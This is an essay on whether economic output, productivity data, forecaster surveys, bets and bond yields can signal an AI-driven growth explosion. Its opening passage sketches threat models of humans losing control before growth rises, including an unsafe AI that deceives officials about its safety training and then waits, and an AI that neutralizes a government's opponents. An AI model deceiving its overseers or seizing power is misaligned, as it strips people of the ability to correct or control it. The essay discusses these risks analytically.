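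Humans could lose control to AI before economic growth accelerates. To raise world output, firms have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, which can take years. Conquest can be quicker; Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. AI must also be cheaper than workers before it can replace millions of them, but a single system could effectively control a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

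An unsafe AI could persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid, and then wait, so it might not have to seize anything. People could also lose control without a scheming AI, for example if governments in a new cold war kept their best systems off the market, or if persuasive AI damaged public debate so badly that people couldn't agree on what to do.

Kokotajlo's example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the world's oceans. Yet on the usual estimates, world output still seemed to be following the same trend it had since ancient times. Anyone waiting for growth to accelerate would have noticed the change in power too late.

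He also describes two futures in which Christiano's test would give a misleading answer. In one, weaker AI is profitable and alarming for years, many projects are equally advanced, and people learn from a series of accidents. But firms deploy the technology so slowly that growth eventually jumps from 3% to 300%. The takeoff would count as fast under the test even though society had plenty of warning.

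In the other, a government seizes the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralizes its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy straight away, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one year. This takeoff counts as slow, although people lose control almost at once.

Kokotajlo would judge takeoff speed by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures had given people a chance to learn, how widely people recognized the danger, and whether one project was far ahead. These conditions are more directly relevant to safety than economic output is. But observers could easily disagree about whether they held, a problem that a numerical definition avoids.

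### When half the goods become nearly free

Another objection is that output statistics might miss much of a technological explosion even if AI reached every part of the economy. Suppose people spend $50 on digital goods and $50 on everything else, and real output is the number of these baskets that $100 will buy. If digital goods become ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and $100 buys 1.82 baskets. If they become 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and $100 buys almost two. Digital goods are a thousand times cheaper in the second case than in the first, but real output is only 10% higher.

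Statistical agencies update their basket of goods over time, weighting the growth of each good by its share of current spending. The next table shows what happens if the quantity of digital goods doubles each year while their share of spending falls.

| Digital goods' share of spending | Growth in their quantity | Addition to output growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50 percentage points |
| 5% | 100% | 5 points |
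| 0.5% | 100% | 0.5 points |

The quantity of digital goods grows at the same rate in every row, but this growth hardly affects total growth once people spend almost nothing on them.

New inventions can even lower measured growth. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) shows this with an economy that at first produces only food, and where food output grows by 5% a year. Somebody then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People are better off, because they have music as well as the food they would have had anyway. But measured growth is now an average of the two rates, weighted by spending. It falls to 3% when music takes half of all spending, and towards 1% as people get their fill of food and spend a still larger share on music.

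If the quartets later disappeared, people would have the same food they would have had without them, but measured output would be lower than if nobody had invented the quartet. Two economies with identical goods can therefore have different real GDP because their past production differed.

Something like this has already happened with books. Digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* are free and unlimited, so readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In an extreme version of Trammell's model, one good after another becomes free in unlimited quantities, but output growth stays constant.

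Trammell accepts that GDP is a good guide to prosperity when comparing countries today, or one country's good and bad years, or the present with the distant past. But he argues that, of two paths the world could take from here, the one with slower GDP growth might have the better technology.

He still considers enormous growth possible. If machines did everything, including making more machines, his central case would be a growth rate six or seven orders of magnitude above today's. But he sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, will permanently keep the growth rate from rising more than tenfold. Allowing for other limits as well, he puts the chance that growth will ever exceed ten times today's rate at about one half. By his estimates, even very advanced automation might not produce the increase in Cotra's 2020 definition.

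### Why some researchers still watch output

Kokotajlo's case did not persuade Christiano. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return, because firms would develop AI products much faster than they had developed earlier technologies. This would let them use each generation of AI in the months or years before a much better one arrived.

A reader also challenged the example of European colonialism, using population as a guide to economic growth. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Even the lower rate was unusually high. If the world's population had grown that fast from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, whereas the usual estimates suggest it increased perhaps 50-fold. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported his view less than he had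 thought.

He and the reader agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better marker than world output, because growth would presumably accelerate there first. An acceleration in Britain could be well under way while world output still looked normal. For AI, American statistics are therefore more useful than global ones.

Trammell also thinks GDP growth might be a reasonable measure of how fast the world seems to be changing, if people's spending is a fair guide to what they pay attention to. He would use other measures for other questions, such as energy consumption for how quickly civilization is using its available resources.

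These replies support a limited use of output as a marker. A rise to 10% growth that lasted several years would be strong evidence that AI was transforming the economy. Growth of 2% or 3% is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because AI's effects on output may be delayed, hidden by the way statisticians weight goods, or too late to matter.

### Years of progress in physical technology

Cotra now prefers a measure other than economic output. On the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2026, she calls output "really important" but sets it aside because it would complicate her argument unnecessarily.

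She measures progress against the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved physical technology over the past 20 years or so, in fields such as batteries, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in mid-2028 AI becomes able to do all of their intellectual work, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace each calendar year would then bring.

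| View | Why progress speeds up, or doesn't | Effect on physical technology |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Software alone makes AI vastly superhuman within months | Little change at first, then centuries of progress in months, weeks or days |
| Slow takeoff | AI's self-improvement also depends on automating factories and the rest of the hardware supply chain | A gradual acceleration that begins before AI can do all the research and transforms the world within years |
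| No takeoff | AI helps research modestly, or merely prevents a slowdown | Progress at close to the old pace |

Cotra fixes the starting date to make the views easier to compare. In practice, she expects people who believe in a slower takeoff to also predict a later date for the automation of science.

A price trend shows how the measure could work. If batteries had been getting 10% cheaper each year and then became 41% cheaper in one year, that would be five years of progress at the old rate. This works even if people spend very little on batteries, so it avoids the problem of goods losing weight in GDP as they get cheaper. But an invention without a past trend is harder to count, and there is no standard way to combine progress in batteries with progress in spacecraft.

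The measure also relates directly to military power. If one country is six months ahead in AI and technology advances by ten years per calendar year, its lead amounts to five years of progress. At 400 years per calendar year, the same lead amounts to two centuries. Cotra thinks much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from different estimates of this number. Many sceptics now expect human-level AI within a decade but doubt that it would change the physical world quickly.

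### How hard the technology is to build

Cotra has argued elsewhere that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably invent things like molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel near the speed of light a year or two after starting research. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) separates this forecast into two claims. It finds it plausible that AI would improve very rapidly once it automated AI research, but questions whether a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing delaying such inventions.

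How soon a technology would arrive depends on how hard it is to develop. At 100 years of progress per calendar year, a technology that would have taken people 50 years to invent would take six months, while one that would have taken them 2,000 years would take 20. Researchers have put much more work into estimating how capable AI will become than into estimating how long people would need to develop each technology.

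Epoch's researchers propose choosing a specific technology, stating assumptions about how many AIs work on it and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long the technology would take. The only public example they could think of is Damon Binder's work on energy. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that its capacity could double in weeks.

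Earlier engineers sometimes managed similar forecasts. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. Epoch's researchers admit that they chose successful examples and that a list of failures might be less encouraging. Tsiolkovsky's calculation also showed only that such a rocket was possible and did not predict when somebody would build one.

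To estimate what a superintelligence could build without knowing what it would be like, Epoch's researchers suggest starting with a billion AIs that are only as good as the best human experts. If those AIs could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. A superintelligence might also succeed where they would fail, by finding a method that human-level researchers would miss.

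The reply identifies a missing step between very capable AI and a transformed world. This doesn't refute Cotra's fast view, but it makes her dates for particular inventions much less certain than her claim that research would speed up.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Neither Cotra's measure nor Epoch's proposal yet produces regular statistics, so anyone looking for signs of an acceleration today has to use economic data. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed tests for finding such signs in that data. He defined an economic singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy and make growth rise rapidly. He used growth of 20% a year as the practical threshold.

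In his model, the economy combines labour, which grows slowly or not at all, with computers and software that keep improving. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, firms can easily replace workers with information technology. Capital then earns a growing share of income, and growth accelerates. In one simulation, where the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25, growth explodes after about 70 years.

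The table gives his results for American data up to about 2015. Its last column shows which tests Stanford's Digital Economy Lab has kept in a more recent project.

| Test | Result | Stanford's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can easily substitute capital for labour | Ambiguous | Dropped, because timely estimates are hard to produce |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Kept |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Kept |
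| Capital is growing faster than output, at an increasing pace | Negative | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Positive | Kept |
| Productivity growth missing from the statistics is rising | Negative | Dropped, because regular estimates are hard to find |

The Stanford researchers' doubt about the ratio of capital to output is reasonable. An economy preparing for automation might build huge numbers of machines before they produced much, which would raise the ratio. The ratio would then fall as the machines became more productive.

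Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He estimated how far off it was by extending the two positive trends. In his simulation, growth passed 20% when capital's share of income reached about 80%. That share had recently been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information technology's share of capital implied a wait of more than a century.

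These dates are the weakest part of the exercise because they come from straight-line projections, which leave out the acceleration that defines an economic singularity. Nordhaus himself called such projections primitive. The tests are more useful for checking whether the economy has begun to change than for predicting when it will.

### Stanford's tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) follows 12 US indicators. The researchers chose direct measures of economic impact over earlier but more speculative signs because any transformation should eventually appear in the direct measures.

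They first measure how each indicator behaved up to 2019, usually from 1997. They then simulate many paths it could have taken after 2019 if it had stayed around its 2010 level, and compare its latest one-year average with the simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

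On 1 July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four were mild and two were strong:

| Class | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; output per hour; energy consumption; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital throughout its supply chain |
| Mild | Real interest rates; electricity generation; information technology's share of business equipment; software's share of the combined stock of software and research |
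| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of all business assets |

The two supply-chain measures directly test whether machines are making machines. Suppose a computer costs $1,000, and its maker and all the suppliers together pay $600 of that in wages. Capital's share across the whole supply chain is then 40%. It would be 100% if machines did everything from mining the metals to assembling the computer. The share for electronics is flat or slightly falling, so there is no sign that workers are becoming less necessary for making AI hardware.

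If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators would fall in the mild or strong classes by chance, and 0.6 in the strong class. The July figures are higher, at six and two. But several indicators overlap, so one boom in software and data centres could move them together.

The word "strong" can also mislead. The researchers compare each indicator with its 2010 level, so one that has kept rising at its old pace can be rated strong. They chose this method deliberately because they count a persistent trend as evidence. Both of the strong indicators have been rising since long before ChatGPT. They fit a slow shift towards an economy based on capital, but they don't show that AI has accelerated it.

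In May, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) had classed seven indicators as neutral, three as mild and two as strong. A single indicator changing class is enough to explain the difference between the two readings. The researchers found no decisive evidence of transformation in either.

### The American economy in the third quarter of 2026

More recent figures look stronger. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter (about 1.1% over the three months), up from an annual rate of 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Investment accounted for much of the acceleration.

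One quarter of growth this fast is not unusual. A chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth rising from 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4% in the second, then falling to 0.2% in the fourth. The bureau also revises its estimates. Its first figure for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, almost a full percentage point below the revised 4.3%.

Output per hour is a better guide than total output to whether AI is making work more productive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, though the increase is much less striking over longer periods.

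| Period | Annual growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

The last figure is higher than the 2.1% reported in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which used preliminary data. Productivity growth has clearly recovered from its slow pace in the 2010s, but only to about its average since the Second World War.

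AI may not be the main reason for the recovery. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and two other Federal Reserve economists judged that AI's effect on overall productivity was still small and that the recent pickup probably reflected causes older than generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The economists did most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the third quarter.

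Workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output as pay and benefits in the third quarter, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. In growth models, labour's share falls when machines replace people, but the actual share was already falling well before AI could have caused the decline.

If workers receive 52.7%, the remaining 47.3% goes to capital in the broad sense Nordhaus used in his projection. If capital's share rose by 0.47 points a year, it would take another 70 years to reach 80%, in about 2096. The record low for labour has therefore hardly changed the date he calculated a decade ago.

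### A boom in spending

AI can raise GDP by adding to demand, when companies spend money building it, or by adding to supply, when people use it to produce more. A boom in demand ends when the spending stops growing, so an economic explosion requires a large increase in supply.

So far, demand accounts for most of the effect. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. The effect was about 0.6% when he included the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend. These are increases in the level of GDP, so they would add that much to growth only once.

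Furman also sees signs that AI is starting to raise productivity, though he calls them debatable and not large. He expects that the effect on demand would roughly reverse if construction stopped and AI shares lost their gains. An investment boom can therefore raise growth for a while without starting a takeoff.

The statistics may also miss part of AI's contribution. Epoch AI estimated in August that they had understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they left out most of the income that Nvidia, the chip designer, generates in the United States. This income is hard to trace because other firms manufacture Nvidia's chips. Epoch thinks the gap could reach two percentage points by 2028. A gap that large would make an acceleration much harder to detect, but correcting the present one would not make normal growth explosive.

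### Telling modest change from an early explosion

Current growth figures are compatible with either a modest or an explosive effect from AI. Suppose growth would be 2% a year without AI. In the modest case, AI adds half a percentage point every year. In the explosive case, it adds only 0.1 points in the first year, but its contribution doubles each year.

| Year | Growth in the modest future | Growth in the explosive future |
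|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| 9 | 2.5% | 27.6% |

For the first three years, the economy heading for explosive growth grows more slowly than the other one. The gap in year 4 is smaller than the latest revision to a single quarter's growth. Year 5 could be mistaken for an ordinary boom, and growth becomes hard to attribute to ordinary causes only in year 6, three years before it approaches 30%.

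Productivity can stagnate or even fall at the start of a technological revolution. Firms that adopted steam engines, electric motors and computers had to spend heavily on reorganizing their work before they saw the full benefit. A year of slow growth would therefore not rule out such a revolution.

Other indicators should move before output does. Companies have to buy chips, build data centres and find electricity before they can run millions of AI workers, so investment and power generation are likely to rise early. Interest rates could rise earlier still, since they depend partly on what investors expect. But these early indicators are also the most likely to give a false alarm. For example, information technology's share of business equipment has only recently returned to the level it reached in the early 2000s, and that earlier high was not followed by explosive economic growth.

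Productivity should rise next, first in work that AI can do on a computer and later across the economy. A sustained rise in total factor productivity would be stronger evidence than a rise in investment, because companies cannot produce it just by spending more. The supply-chain measure for electronics would be even more specific. If capital's share of the cost of making chips and computers started climbing towards 100%, machines would be close to reproducing themselves without human labour.

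The lack of such signs is more reassuring if Cotra's slow takeoff view is right than if her fast takeoff view is. In her slow takeoff, physical production starts to change before AI can do all scientific research. There is little sign of this in American manufacturing, where output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year to the third quarter. In her fast takeoff, physical technology barely changes until AI is far beyond human ability, so factories could look much as they do now until then.

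## What forecasters, bettors and markets expect

Economic statistics measure past activity, so they may give little warning if AI's largest effects come suddenly. Surveys, bets and interest rates give some idea of what people expect. The typical economist expects American growth to stay below 4% a year even if AI overtakes people at most tasks by 2030. Others have bet on growth of at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033.

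### Growth forecasts for three levels of AI

The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. They took eight hours on average to complete the survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

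Respondents read three scenarios for how capable AI might be by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate scenario 47% and the rapid scenario 14%.

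Respondents then forecast American GDP growth, first overall and then assuming each scenario in turn. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

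At the highest figure, 5.3%, output would double only about every 13 years, and explosive growth would be nearly six times as fast. A minority expect much more growth than the medians. When Karger and colleagues combined the forecasts into one distribution for each group, they capped growth at 10%, though some AI experts had forecast well above that.

The economists said they were cautious mainly because people take time to adopt new technology. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Some also mentioned shortages of chips and energy, an ageing population and trade wars. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that several economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect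 AI to make major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

The sample is a weakness of Karger and colleagues' survey. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted (3%) finished it, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference, but that doesn't rule out that people willing to spend a day forecasting AI's effects think differently from those who declined.

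In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a separate panel about how important AI would be by 2040. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would by then matter at least as much as agriculture did, which would make it transformative. They were more likely to give AI a high rating than nine months earlier, and superforecasters had shifted further in the same direction. Yet the median expert still expected human-level AI only in 2050, if it came this century. The experts were predicting when most of the panel would agree that such AI existed, which could be some time after it arrived.

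### A world much like 2026

In another of the institute's surveys from last spring, about 80% of each group (economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public) expected little to look different by the end of 2030, according to *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026).

This is weaker evidence about growth than it seems. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) points out that the question was about how the world would look, and nobody had to forecast GDP. An acceleration could also be hard to notice at first, since a contribution from AI that doubles every year can stay small for several years, so the 80% could be right about 2030 and still be surprised a few years later.

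The same article quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions like a singularity, a prospect he called outlandish. At the growth rates the median economist expects, GDP would not reach that size, in today's prices, until about 2050.

### Asking about AI instead of growth

In an Anthropic Institute survey in August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults about AI itself, then used the institute's economic model to calculate what their answers meant for GDP. The questions covered when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs.

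About a quarter of respondents thought AI could already build and maintain a software product. 52% expected it to run a small online business with no employees by 2030, and 39% expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then, though 40% thought it never would. The median respondent expected people to use AI for 40% of the work it could do, and AI to cut the time such work takes by about a third.

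In the model, these median answers make GDP about 8% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. Over four years, that adds about two percentage points a year, bringing annual growth to around 4%. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly for a growth forecast, the median was 2.4%.

The two surveys cover slightly different years, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the method matters. People who forecast growth probably start from recent growth and adjust it a little. People who answer questions about tasks never see what their answers imply for the economy, so they can't reject a result they find absurd. The result also depends on the model's assumptions about how time saved on tasks turns into output. The median respondent's answers also don't show how divided the public is. About 30% expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to save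 at least half the time.

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading economists whether AI would substantially increase growth in income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. It didn't define "substantially", so one economist could agree with half a percentage point in mind and another with five. Karger and colleagues summarize the centre's polling as showing broad agreement that AI will raise productivity, but uncertainty about how much.

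In the panel's comments, Daron Acemoglu of MIT wrote that large effects would require applications that did not yet exist, and that complex organizations would take time to adopt them. Chad Syverson of Chicago expected substantial gains but thought statistics would probably understate them at first. Pete Klenow of Stanford said that stock market investors seemed to expect faster growth.

Macroeconomists who forecast the next few years seem more concerned about an end to the AI boom than about runaway growth. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes a survey from the end of November in which they expected growth to continue. Their most common forecast was that the next recession would start in 2029 or later, and they thought its most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending.

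### A bet on 15% growth

Survey forecasters lose nothing by being wrong, which is one reason to look at bets. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Andrew Ho and Ben Moll, the economist who called double-digit growth extremely unlikely.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, America's real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. A rebound from a recession would not be enough to win, because output is compared with its previous peak. If output fell from 100 to 90 and then grew by 17%, it would reach about 105, only 5% above the old peak. The bettors also agreed to count only humans as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

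The stakes imply a break-even probability. If *p* is the chance of 15% growth, MacAskill's side has a chance *p* of winning $240,000 and a chance 1 − *p* of losing $60,000. The bet is fair when

*p* × 240,000 = (1 − *p*) × 60,000,

which gives *p* = 60,000 / 300,000, or 20%. MacAskill's side should expect to make money if the true chance is higher, and Moll's side if it is lower.

In those calculations, a dollar is equally valuable whoever wins. But after explosive growth, most people might be so rich that an extra $40,000 would hardly matter to them. If a dollar in that world is worth *v* times as much as a dollar in an ordinary one, the break-even probability becomes 1 / (1 + 4*v*).

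| Value of a dollar after explosive growth | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| The same as otherwise | 20% |
| Half | 33% |
| A quarter | 50% |
| A tenth | 71% |

Someone who thought explosive growth had a 40% chance could therefore sensibly bet against it, if they valued a dollar in a world made rich by that growth at a quarter of a dollar in an ordinary one. For the same reason, someone who bets on explosive growth probably thinks its chance is well above 20%. So the bet is better evidence of the optimists' beliefs than of the sceptics', though Moll has made his doubts clear elsewhere.

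The bettors dealt with some of these problems. They linked the stakes to consumer prices, which protects the winners from inflation but doesn't account for money mattering less to richer people. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or on preventing other catastrophes, and the value of that money depends on what such charities could still do. No one has put money aside, so the winners will have to trust the losers to pay. If AI killed everyone before growth took off, nobody could collect, so people who expect that outcome have little reason to bet.

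*A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, treats the bet as a sincere disagreement and sides with Moll. Only five people staked money, so the bet can't measure what experts in general believe, but it shows that the disagreement is specific enough for one side to be proved wrong.

### Earlier bets on world output

Earlier bets covered longer periods and the whole world. Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to replace human workers and speed up growth, made two of them in 2023, one with Ted Sanders and one with the economist Bryan Caplan. Holden Karnofsky later made one with Caplan.

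| Bet | What the side expecting drastic change needs | Deadline | Stakes | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's side and Moll's side | American output per person up 15% | End of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |
| Barnett and Sanders | World output or energy use more than 30% above its previous yearly peak | Start of 2043 | $1,000 against $4,000, in an index fund | 20% |
| Barnett and Caplan | World output more than 30% above its previous yearly peak | Start of 2043 | $500 against $2,000, in shares | 20% |
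| Karnofsky and Caplan | World output at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |

In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan explains that he and Barnett set the stakes as a number of shares because $2,000 in cash would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right. This helps if share prices rise with the economy. Caplan argues that technology always runs into hundreds of bottlenecks, the worst of them political, and asks how output could more than double in a year when building permits take a decade. But Barnett would win with growth just above 30%, which is much less than a doubling.

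Karnofsky wins his bet with Caplan if world output quadruples in twenty years. A single year of 30% growth would be enough to win Barnett's bets but not this one. Output would quadruple if it grew by 7.2% a year, so Karnofsky could win without any year of explosive growth. If growth stayed at 3% until 2039, it would have to average about 21% over the next five years for him to win.

Karnofsky also wins if output halves, because he expects AI to have dramatic effects but is unsure whether they will be good or bad. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky believes he would have lost this bet over every previous twenty-year period. The bet is cancelled if either of them dies before it ends, so even this bet doesn't cover extinction. Caplan will judge the result and has promised to count production that official statistics miss, such as goods that AI systems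 make in space for their own purposes.

The odds barely changed between 2023 and 2026, but the time allowed fell from almost twenty years to just over seven. This might mean that people willing to bet on explosive growth now think it is closer. The evidence is weak, because the new bet involves different people, a lower threshold and a single country.

### Why interest rates should respond to AI

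Far more money is at stake in the bond market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation, would be high if investors expected either explosive growth or human extinction.

The argument starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to put money aside now and more reason to borrow, and someone who expects to be dead has no reason to save at all. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer more interest. A textbook formula for the real interest rate is

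*r* = *ρ* + *γ* × *g* + *m*,

where *ρ* measures people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption, *γ* is how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer, and *m* is the yearly risk of death. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1, *g* is 2% and *m* is zero, the rate is 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

Investors' uncertainty weakens the signal considerably. Suppose they see some chance that growth will stay at 2% for five years and then run at 30% for the next five, and otherwise expect 2% throughout. The middle column of the table shows the yearly rate on a ten-year loan that the formula's assumptions imply. The last column shows the rate if the possible outcome is extinction before the loan is due, instead of explosive growth.

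| Chance investors give it | Rate if they fear or hope for explosive growth | Rate if they fear extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 9.9% |

A 20% chance of explosive growth raises the interest rate by only 1.6 percentage points because lenders care most about the future in which they will need the money. If growth is ordinary, consumption rises by 22% over ten years and the repayment is useful. If growth is explosive, consumption rises almost fivefold and the repayment hardly matters, so this possibility has little effect on what people will pay for the bond today. Interest rates could therefore reveal a widespread conviction that explosive growth was coming, but not clearly reveal that investors saw it as an unlikely but serious possibility.

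### Evidence from bonds

Chow and colleagues tested whether growth expectations affect real interest rates. They used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, because these show the real rate directly. They compared yields on these bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth.

The series begin between 1985 and 1999 and end in 2022, so most of these long periods overlap, and Chow and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. They also found that real rates rose when professional forecasters raised their long-term growth forecasts, and when valuable new patents gave investors a reason to expect more growth. They got similar results with data from 89 countries, where they estimated real rates by subtracting the inflation forecasters expected from ordinary bond yields.

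This is good evidence that the effect exists in normal times. But all the countries were growing at ordinary rates, so it doesn't show how bond markets would behave if investors expected 30% growth.

Share prices are harder to interpret, which is a problem for Klenow's remark about the stock market. Explosive growth would raise companies' future profits, but the higher interest rates that came with it would make those profits worth less today. Chow and colleagues show that either effect could be larger. A risk of extinction would also lower share prices, so investors who expected AI to be powerful could either raise or lower them.

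American real rates have risen somewhat. In July 2026, the Stanford tracker rated them as mild evidence of transformation, though its 2010 baseline may be unusually low because it came soon after a financial crisis. The table suggests that real rates would rise by almost five percentage points if investors in general thought explosive growth had an even chance of happening. A rise that large would probably have put them in the tracker's "strong" class.

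### What the bond market might miss

The lack of a large rise in interest rates is reassuring only if bond traders have thought carefully about AI. If few of them take explosive growth seriously, rates will reflect what the rest believe. Those who do expect it may have too little money to move a market as large as the one for government bonds.

Traders can profit before growth accelerates, which bettors can't. A trader who borrows ten-year bonds and sells them gains as soon as other investors come to expect faster growth and push real interest rates up. If the real rate rose from 2% to 5%, the price of a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end would fall by about a quarter. But the trader could lose money for years before that happened, and if opinion changed only weeks before an explosion in growth, there would be little time to enjoy the gain.

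A rise in interest rates would be ambiguous too. AI companies need money to build data centres, and heavy borrowing raises rates whether or not the investment pays off. Econbrowser notes that the largest cloud-computing companies plan to increase their capital spending by $500 billion from its 2026 level. That spending alone could raise rates, even if every investor expected AI to add only half a percentage point to growth. Government borrowing can also raise rates.

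### Whether the disagreement is about AI or the economy

Published forecasts vary even more than the surveys. The economist Tom Cunningham collected them in a table in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). In some of the earliest entries, Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, and three academic economists expected 2.8. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a full range of 0.1 to 30 points a year. If growth without AI were 2% a year, the economy after ten years would be 1.23 times its starting size at the bottom of that range and about 16 times at the top.

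Cunningham thinks forecasters disagree mostly about how fast AI's abilities will improve and largely agree on the economics. Karger and colleagues found the opposite in economists' long-run forecasts, where different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the variation than different expectations about AI did.

A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The median growth forecast for the late 2040s is only one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than overall, so raising the scenario's probability from 6.7% to 20% adds little more than a tenth of a point to expected growth. Within the rapid scenario, the median economist's forecast ranged much more widely, from 1% growth at the 10th percentile to 7% at the 90th.

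The survey's design may explain part of this result. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the long-run forecasts are for 2045 to 2049. Two economists who accept the same scenario for 2030 could expect very different AI fifteen years later, and Karger and colleagues' method would count this difference as a disagreement about economics.

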